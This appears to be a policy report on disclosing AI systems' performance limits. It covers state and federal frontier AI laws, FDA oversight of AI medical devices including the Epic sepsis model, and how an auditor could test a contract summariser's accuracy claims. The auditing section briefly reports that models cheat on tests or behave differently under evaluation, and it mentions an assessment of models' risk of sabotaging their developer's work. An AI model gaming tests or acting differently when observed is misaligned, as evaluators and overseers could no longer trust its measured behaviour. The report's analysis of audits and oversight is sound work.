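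The amendments brought the act close to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" and consider the convergence more important. One set of rules makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. But if Hochul's complaint was a lack of specificity, California was an odd model, since its law sets no standard for how to run or report an evaluation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says the RAISE Act targets catastrophic harm, while most state AI laws deal with bias or the deception of consumers. With that focus, the act would not provide the online shop with an error rate for refunds.

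Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a third law of this kind on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires a transparency report with the same contents as California's. It also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. That requirement would be worth copying in a law on operational limits, because buyers could then use software to compare the error rates of 20 models on 50,000-token contracts instead of searching through 20 system cards.

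Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text, the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, and a developer that fails to arrange an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. An audit could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if its model had become worse at a task such as reading contracts.

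Supporters of the law, including the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights in *Show Your Work* (2026), value the audits because they test whether companies keep their promises. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry strongly influenced. Much of the industry also campaigned against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

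Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves judgement to buyers. The comparison makes the frontier laws sound slightly more useful to buyers than they are. A company that issues stock has to disclose its revenue and losses, which most investors want to know, while a company choosing a model for contract work learns the model's release date and supported languages.

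### The RISE Act's exchange of disclosure for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a different approach in June 2025. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would let developers choose whether to publish documentation and give those that did immunity from some lawsuits. The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. The start date in its text, 1 December 2025, has already gone by.

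The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Such a professional must hold a licence or similar authorisation, owe a duty of care and exercise independent judgement, as doctors and lawyers do. A typical case would be a law firm using the contract summariser for its clients. The immunity would not cover the refund agent, because no learned professional is involved, and most recruiters would not count as learned professionals.

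To gain immunity, the summariser company would need three documents. It would have to publish the first two before releasing the program:

- **A model card**, describing training data sources, evaluation methods, performance metrics, intended uses, limitations and measures against errors.
- **A model specification**, containing the instructions that shape the program's behaviour, including the hidden ones it receives before a user types anything.
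- **Documentation for professionals**, describing "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use".

The card must include metrics, which is more than any of the state laws require on everyday performance. The bill does not specify which metrics, but the company must describe them in line with industry standards and at least as rigorously as its "industry peers". If its competitors publish one accuracy figure for contracts of all lengths, it can do the same. It might have to publish results at several lengths, or risk losing immunity, if they began to do so. The bill itself would not require companies to document performance limits or how performance degrades, although competition could eventually lead them to document both.

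A law firm could use the specification to see what the company instructed the program to do, such as leaving out standard clauses to save space. That could explain why a termination clause was missing, but the specification would not show how often this happens. If the company published it, competitors could copy instructions that took months to refine. The company could remove trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each removal in writing.

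The bill requires a company to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a recurring failure in its program or releasing a new version. Suppose the company discovers on 1 March that its program regularly misses prices changed by an amendment, but does not revise its documents. If a lawyer relies on a summary with the old price in June, the client can sue the company for the resulting loss. The client would have to show that the missing update caused the harm, so the company might keep its immunity if the lawyer never read the documentation. The 30-day period is much shorter than the EU's six-month cycle for updating training-data summaries.

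As in Colorado, however, the duty covers only known limitations. A company that never tests its product on amended contracts has no known failure to disclose, so the disclosure deadline never applies. The bill denies immunity for recklessness, and a court might consider it reckless to sell a contract summariser without testing it on amendments. Recklessness would be harder to argue if the missing tests were on Polish contracts or poor scans. The bill would be stronger if it made immunity depend on a minimum set of tests.

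Sen. Cynthia Lummis argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the RISE Act creates "predictable standards" and does not amount to blanket immunity. Professionals would still have to check what an AI system produces, but would have better information to do it with. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* likewise presents the bill as a way to make AI products more transparent to professionals, who now have to use them as black boxes.

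The exchange could still leave clients worse off. If a careful lawyer checks a summary and reasonably overlooks a subtle error, the client may be unable to recover anything, because the lawyer was not negligent and the developer is immune. The lawyer's checks would also depend on the developer's disclosures. If the documentation showed errors in 2% of short contracts and 9% of long ones, the firm could read every long contract in full. A developer that disclosed only that "accuracy may decline with length" would have the same protection, but the firm would have to guess which summaries to check. Developers would have a reason to test more widely if immunity covered only errors in conditions for which they had published test results.

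Developers would be more likely to accept the exchange if they feared being sued. A company that expects lawsuits to cost it $30,000 a year might keep its instructions secret, while one that sells to thousands of doctors might publish everything. Some companies would therefore publish documentation and others would not, which matters less to a buyer who can refuse to deal with companies that have none. Texas and the 2024 version of Colorado's act created a weaker incentive of the same kind by giving legal defences to companies that follow NIST's guidance.

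### Federal proposals on frontier models

The broadest federal proposal of 2026, the Great American AI Act, follows the state frontier laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on 4 June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and release decisions, as well as a safety report before releasing each new frontier model. These safety requirements do not call for error rates under changing conditions, so developers would not have to document a model's performance limits or how its performance degrades.

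The draft would also override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors argue the country needs more uniform rules and that a law must be bipartisan to last. A developer would find one national report easier to prepare than several state ones.

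The act's effect on disclosure of operational limits would depend on which state laws its final wording displaced. Replacing SB 53 with a similar federal duty would change little for someone buying a contract summariser. But if the act also displaced Colorado's law, employers there could lose their right to be told a hiring tool's known limitations, and get only reports on catastrophic risk instead.

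Opposition came from both parties. Republican Chip Roy called the draft's limits on state law a "non-starter". The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to support the draft, writing in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House.

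A separate executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, without requiring a licence, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Early access may help officials find dangerous capabilities, but it does not give buyers information about a model's performance limits or how its performance degrades.

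## What medical-device regulation shows about stated limits

The United States already requires something close to documented operational limits for medical devices. Before selling most AI devices, a manufacturer must state the product's purpose and show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well it performs. By September 2026, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Researchers can therefore study what manufacturers disclose under this requirement and how their products perform afterwards.

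### From intended use to label

Suppose a company makes a program that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The company first writes the indications for use, which specify the condition, the patients and the setting. The program might be for adults, for X-rays from fixed hospital machines, and for use by a radiologist who also reads the image. These indications work like a simple operational design domain that excludes children and portable machines.

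The company then tests the program on patients who fit that description. Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The older product's performance is a rough minimum for the new one. If the older product finds 90% of collapsed lungs, a new program that finds 75% will have trouble getting clearance. After clearing a device, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence.

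The company also writes the labelling, which includes the indications, instructions and warnings. The company might warn that nobody has tested the program on children. A doctor can still use the program on a child, because the FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, and generally leaves medical decisions to doctors.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance specifically for AI devices. The draft recommends that manufacturers report results for different groups of patients, explain known limitations to users and plan how to monitor performance, and it includes a sample model card. The agency asked for comments on what users need to know and how best to tell them. The guidance is still a draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

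### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for software that a company retrains every few months, so the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. A plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without seeking a new clearance.

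The X-ray company could plan to retrain its program for portable machines. The plan might require testing the program on 400 portable X-rays, 80 of which show a collapsed lung. The company may release the update only if the program detects at least 72 of the 80 collapsed lungs and does no worse than before on X-rays from fixed machines. If the program detects only 65, the company has to keep improving it or apply for a new clearance.

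The company has to commit to the test and the pass mark before it knows the result, so it can't choose an easier measure after seeing the scores, as the contract-summariser company could. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress passed a law giving the FDA explicit authority over them. The law also lets the agency require a manufacturer to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

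However, a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines, the program's accuracy may fall even though its code has not changed.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. It was interested in "identifying and managing performance drift", including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). According to Medical Device Network, manufacturers have mostly evaluated such devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot reveal later changes.

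The agency continued consulting through much of 2026, and in August it asked about monitoring again, this time for generative AI. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

### What manufacturers disclose

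The FDA's public summaries often lack basic facts about testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted what the summaries of 691 devices left out:

| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics of the people in the test | 95.5% |
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Whether the data were collected before or after the study began | 55.9% |
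| Number of people in the test | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

Only 53 summaries, or about 8%, reported prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study before collecting the data. Six reported a randomised trial.

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 60 of 300 X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the program found 54 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 95%. The sample might include only a few collapsed lungs in patients over 80.

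FDA reviewers see the full application, so a sparse summary does not prove the testing was poor. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the summary, the label and whatever the company's sales staff provide.

Researchers could probably produce some of the missing results with little extra work. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 studies that tested radiology products. In 392 of them, the researchers reported how many patients were in particular age, sex or racial groups, but only 83 studies gave the product's performance for any such group. Many researchers evidently had the data to calculate separate error rates but either did not calculate them or did not publish them.

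Evidence that AI devices help patients is even rarer, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates. Showing that a device helps patients is a much higher standard than measuring its accuracy. The paper's automated search for published studies may also have missed some.

### Do better-documented devices fail less often?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation.

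| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be on the recall list. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices, the difference shrank to a 39% higher rate of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Hardware mattered more, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of those that were only software.

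The finding on use is more relevant to documenting limits. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 were recalled. Ren and colleagues suggest that these problems may arise when hospitals use devices in settings unlike those they were made for. If so, stating the limits more clearly might have prevented some of the problems, though this category also includes ordinary user mistakes.

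Recalls are a poor measure of silent failures because someone has to notice a problem before a device is recalled. If an X-ray program and the radiologist both miss a collapsed lung and the patient dies, the hospital may never connect the death to the software.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital model performing worse than its developer reported involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not cleared the model, so the case is evidence about documentation written without a regulator's review.

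Epic gave its customers a "model brief" for its sepsis model. The brief reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only people with institutional access can read the briefs, so most outsiders could not check what Epic had said.

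In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44 and raised false alarms for about 160 other patients.

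A hospital could not have worked out these numbers from Epic's AUROC range, because they depend on the alert threshold and on how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients. A later study at the same university used the same threshold and found an almost identical AUROC of 0.62, but only 8% of alerts were correct. Sepsis was less common among those patients, which by itself makes a larger share of alerts false.

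The range also did not show buyers how much results would vary. In a study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. Epic's figures were therefore achievable, but a hospital could not tell in advance whether it would achieve them.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give three likely reasons for the difference. One is that the model used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders them usually already suspects an infection. Another is that Epic had not compared the model's predictions with a clinical definition of sepsis. The third is that the model did not carry over well to other hospitals.

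Only some of Epic's figures for its other models were too high. Its end-of-life index scored 0.89 in the company's tests and 0.76 in outside ones, but its patient deterioration index scored 0.80 in the company's tests and 0.79 in outside ones. A hospital comparing Epic's briefs on the two models would have had little reason to trust one more than the other.

### What changed after the Michigan study

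Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can now adjust it to their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past visits to do so. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems. All four had adjusted the new model first, so the study does not show how well it works without adjustment.

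The new version also comes with a usable limit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless routine blood count results are available, because those scores varied too much in its own tests. Hospital software can check both conditions automatically.

This limit matters more at some hospitals than at others. About 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta developed within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 30% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues left these patients out and set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, which comes to about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that read only the headline result would expect the model to catch more cases than it does. Doctors may recognise some of the early cases without the model's help, however.

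The threshold needed to catch 60% also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Epic recommended 37 everywhere, Michigan would miss many cases that a lower threshold would catch. Even with a suitable threshold for each site, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

An old version can stay in use even when its replacement is better documented. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, while 95 were using its replacement.

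### The FDA's position on generative AI

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices, and it has no formal policy on them. In August, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance within its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027.

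The main difficulty with medical chatbots, as with other text models, is that people can ask them almost anything. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Benchmarks would first test a device's medical knowledge, analysis, communication, safety behaviour and performance across different populations. The manufacturer would then confirm the results on real patient data, perhaps by running the device alongside doctors without letting it affect care. A suitable minimum might be a median clinician's performance on the same task.

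The two-stage test still needs a specific use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency would evaluate the final product as well as the underlying model. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the FDA skipped the more basic question of how to write design requirements for a device whose answers vary, even though manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from those requirements.

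The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might regularly repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of the device's answers. This approach could bring useful products to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Lenz says the FDA has offered this exchange for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

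### What carries over to general-purpose models

Change control plans would suit many products built on general-purpose models. Before Google releases its next model, the company that sells the online shop's refund agent could commit to testing the new model on 500 past requests and switching only if it gets at most ten refunds wrong. The shop would know the pass mark in advance. But the plan works only if the company controls when it switches. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how device manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model.

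Local testing also applies outside medicine. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, comparing its scores with patient outcomes before any doctor acts on the scores. The shop could test its refund agent the same way for a month. This takes time and money, which small hospitals and small shops are least able to spare.

Indications for use are much harder to apply to the model itself, because nobody has fixed its uses. Without these indications, a developer cannot decide whom to include in the test, which errors matter or what to compare the results with.

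Relying on intended use also creates a loophole. The FDA does not currently oversee general chatbots that their developers do not offer for medical purposes, even if people ask them medical questions. At an FDA committee meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use language models reported using them for mental health. If a duty to document limits covered only the uses a developer names, the developer could document less by naming fewer uses.

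The FDA's idea for underlying models avoids this problem because it does not depend on a particular use. A model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential "master file", and a device manufacturer could refer to it with permission. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, and what the developer promises about updates. The manufacturer would still have to show independently that its device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

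Developers might disclose more in confidence than they would publish. But buyers would not see these disclosures, just as they do not see the EU's technical files. A hospital would learn of a weakness recorded in such a file only if the manufacturer also put it on the label.

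## How an auditor could check the documents

An auditor who can see both a developer's confidential records and the product on sale can find out whether they match. Suppose a large law firm refuses to buy the contract summariser until someone has checked its documentation, so the company hires an auditor. The documentation makes three statements:

- On 3 March, version 2.1 made material errors in 4% of 500 English contracts, each 50,000 tokens long.
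- The error rate is no higher than 5% for English contracts of up to 70,000 tokens.
- Accuracy may be lower for scanned contracts.

The audit takes seven steps, most of which need more than a customer account.

| Step | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the tested version is the one on sale | A customer account, the tested copy, and the settings of both |
| Turn each statement into a testable claim | The documentation, and staff who can answer questions about it |
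| Check the company's records | Internal test logs, including unpublished tests, and the lawyers' marks |
| Rerun the company's tests | The 500 contracts, the marking instructions and the tested copy |
| Run unseen tests inside the boundary | The public interface, with a high limit on use |
| Search for failures near the edge | The public interface, and ideally control of the settings |
| Compare the results with field data | Usage logs, complaints and a sample of customers' contracts |

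Most outside evaluators could do only part of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. With that access, an auditor can test the summariser but can't see how the company arrived at 4%. A notified body or the EU's AI Office could follow the same steps with the access EU law gives it.

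### The version and the claim

Two products with the same version number may still differ. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that leave the model unchanged, such as new hidden instructions, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models. The summariser company might have tested its program at a high effort setting and then sold it at a lower one.

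The auditor can compare the settings but should also compare the outputs. A language model rarely writes the same summary twice, so the comparison has to be statistical. For example, the auditor could have each copy summarise the same 200 contracts ten times. If 98% of the tested copy's summaries include the termination clause and only 91% of the customer copy's do, the products differ. The auditor should open the customer account under another name so that the company can't give the auditor a better version.

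This check is accurate only for the day the auditor does it. The summariser company can update its program the following week without telling anyone, and the company hosting the underlying model can change the model without telling the summariser company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Comparing the outputs takes little enough work to repeat every week, because software can look for a termination clause without a lawyer's help.

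The auditor must then decide what would make each statement false. The first statement is nearly complete, though it doesn't define a material error or say where the contracts came from. The third is compatible with any result, because accuracy that "may be lower" may also be the same. The auditor should ask for a figure and, if the company has none, report the statement as untestable instead of passing it. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, similarly says policymakers must work with developers and researchers to define and report evaluations more rigorously.

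Even a precise claim can be hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. For example, two lawyers may disagree about whether a missing notice period is a material error. Before the main test, the auditor could ask both to mark the same 50 summaries. If they disagree on five, their 10% disagreement rate is higher than the 4% error rate the auditor wants to check, and the marking instructions need more work.

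### Records and reruns

The company's lawyers found errors in 20 of the 500 summaries and marked the other 480 as correct. The auditor's lawyers could mark a random 100 of those 480 again. If they find errors in three of them, about 14 of the 480 probably contain errors. That would bring the total to 34 of the 500 summaries, or nearly 7%. Because the sample is only 100 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%, but the auditor would have good reason to mark the rest.

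The records also matter because a company can mislead buyers without falsifying anything. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, and the company tests five separate batches of 500 contracts but publishes only the lowest error rate, which will average about 3.9%. If the auditor reruns that batch, the result will probably be close to the published one, because the batch happens to contain easier contracts. The auditor could detect the selection only from the logs of the other four batches.

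If the company had deleted those logs, an auditor might still detect the extra batches from its bills. Each batch contains 25 million tokens, so the model host's invoice for five batches should be about five times as high as for one. Brundage and colleagues propose a much larger version of this check for companies that train frontier models. Auditors would account for a company's computing power to find out whether it had carried out undisclosed training runs.

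Sometimes an auditor checks records because repeating the work would be too expensive. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain them to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. The tests took a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their comments led it to change the final procedure. The review was useful, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and supplied the evidence.

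Rerunning the 500 contracts is still worthwhile. If the auditor gets 45 errors instead of 20, the company marked too generously, tested a different version or reported the wrong number. If the auditor gets about 20, the company probably ran the test it described. That result supports the first statement but is weaker evidence for the second, which covers contracts the company has never seen.

### How many unseen tests

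To check the second statement, the auditor needs contracts that the underlying model was not trained on. Publicly filed contracts may be in its training data, and a model can do better on text it was trained on. The summariser company may not know whether they are, since another company trained the model. The auditor could use contracts signed after the model's training ended, matched to the old ones for length and number of cross-references. If the error rate is 4% on the old contracts and 9% on the new ones, the old score probably overstated the program's accuracy.

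The new contracts also have to stay secret, or the company could adjust its program to them. This is difficult because everything the auditor sends through the public interface arrives on the company's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests need protection, and that current methods protect the tests particularly poorly. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used secure hardware to hide each side's material from the other. So far, the trial has involved only small systems that are not in commercial use. An auditor without such hardware can use each contract once and then replace it.

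The number of contracts depends on what the auditor wants to prove. The cheapest test requires a perfect score. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen contracts would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

Zero errors in 59 tests therefore supports an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. But a single error would leave too little evidence for that claim, and a program with a true error rate of 4% would pass all 59 tests only 9% of the time. The test doesn't suit this program because its error rate isn't far below the stated limit.

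The auditor could instead look for evidence that the statement is false. Suppose the law firm would tolerate a rate slightly above 5% but wants to know if it is as high as 8%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a company whose rate is exactly 5%, and wants an 80% chance of catching a rate of 8%. The standard values for those two choices are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of tests is:

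((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05))² = about 383

The auditor would expect about 19 errors if the error rate were 5% and 31 if it were 8%, and would reject the statement if there were 27 or more errors. A program with an 8% error rate would still pass one time in five.

Smaller differences take many more tests to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 3,100. A company with a true rate of 4% would need about 2,700 tests to have an 80% chance of proving that its rate was below 5%. If the law put the burden of proof on companies, they would need many tests to support even honest statements, but if auditors had to prove statements wrong, many slightly inaccurate ones would stand.

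### Too many combinations

These figures are for one set of conditions. Suppose the auditor wants to vary length, language, scan quality, the number of cross-references and the number of amendments. With four levels of each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. At 383 tests per combination, the audit needs about 392,000 contracts. If a lawyer takes half an hour to check each summary, that is more than a century of full-time work. Even if the program's error rate were exactly 5% everywhere, the test would wrongly reject about 51 combinations by chance.

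The auditor can get a fair estimate of the overall error rate with about a thousandth of the work by checking a random sample of 383 contracts from those that customers upload. But the auditor would learn less about rare cases. If long scanned contracts make up 1% of uploads, the sample will contain about four of them. Even if the program got 20% of such contracts wrong, there would be a 41% chance that all four summaries were correct.

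An auditor could instead sample by risk. They might choose the 12 combinations where errors seem most likely or would do the most harm, such as long scanned contracts with several amendments, and test each one 383 times. These 4,596 tests could uncover serious problems. But the auditor can't average the results into an overall error rate without knowing how common each combination is, and may have missed riskier combinations.

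The auditor can also use a standard method to cover pairs of conditions, choosing 16 combinations so that every level of each condition appears once with every level of each other condition. This takes 6,128 tests and would catch a problem with, for example, Polish scans. It might miss a problem that occurs only in long Polish scans, because most groups of three conditions never appear together.

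For this product, I expect an auditor to combine the first two methods, but one lawyer would still need more than a year to check nearly 5,000 contracts.

 

### The edge and the field

The company calculated the 70,000-token boundary from tests at 50,000 and 150,000 tokens, so the auditor should test close to it. Confirming the exact figure isn't realistic. If errors rise gradually, the rate at 80,000 tokens would be about 5.5%, and telling that from 5% would take thousands of tests at each length. Telling 5% from 15% takes only about 45 tests, so the auditor can easily check whether performance drops sharply just past the boundary. That matters more to a law firm than whether the boundary is really at 66,000 tokens.

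The auditor should also try to make the program fail. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which security experts look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones rather than follow a checklist. For the summariser, a tester might write a contract that defines "the price" on page 2, changes the definition on page 40 and amends it again in an annex. If the summariser fails on 30 of 1,000 such contracts, the company learns what to fix or add to its stated limits, but it can't infer a 3% error rate in ordinary use, because the tester chose the contracts to cause trouble.

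Models can also cheat on tests or behave differently in them than in normal use. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of British hacking tests cheated.

Field data help with that problem, because they come from ordinary work. The auditor could draw 383 summaries at random from the past month and have lawyers compare them with the original contracts. Law firms would have to consent, and the auditor might have to read the contracts at the company's offices and on its computers. If the error rate is 8% in the field and 4% in the company's test, either customers' contracts are harder or the product has changed. Comparing the contract lengths and the share of scanned contracts in the two samples would help the auditor tell which.

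Complaints are a poor substitute for this sample because customers rarely check the summaries. If the program writes 2,000 summaries a month and 4% contain a material error, customers receive 80 bad summaries but may notice and report only six. A company that published the complaint rate of 0.3% as its error rate would understate the actual rate of 4%.

### What the auditor can conclude

An audit can show that a statement is false, with a known risk of error. It can also show that the company produced a figure honestly, meaning it ran the test it described on the product it sells and reported all the results. An audit cannot show that the product has no limits beyond those documented.

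More tests don't remove that last problem. If the auditor found no errors in 3,000 random contracts, they could put the error rate below about 0.1%, but only for the kind of contract in the sample. If none of the contracts were in Polish, the result would be no evidence about Polish contracts. The AI Security Institute similarly holds that independent evaluations in its own field can verify companies' claims but cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe.

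Buyers may still read more into an audit than the auditor intended. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have long had this problem because the public believes an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A useful report on the summariser would list the untested conditions next to the ones it passed, along with any records the company refused to hand over. If a company refuses without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

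### Levels of access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Length | Estimated cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of the model through an interface; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between the company's stated policies and its documentation |
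| 2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results and careless practice |
| 3 | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

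In January 2026, they considered only the first level achievable. They expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year and the others in 2027 at the earliest. Their examples of early first-level audits include a review by the evaluation organisation METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

The third step of the summariser audit needs second-level access, because a first-level auditor would mostly have to rely on the company's account of how it ran the test. The audit need not cost $1 million, because it covers one product and a few statements. Marking 383 summaries takes about 190 hours. Even so, a start-up with a dozen customers might not be able to afford the audit.

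Key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how to make the results useful. Anthropic published its own proposal in June. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and the company's most capable models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill. They could publish criticism freely as long as they protected confidential information. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

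The proposal, particularly the freedom to publish, would be a good model for access to the summariser company's records. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, not everyday errors.

### Who pays the auditor

The summariser company hired its auditor, so an auditor who rejects the 5% statement may not get hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They recommend disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. At their third level, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

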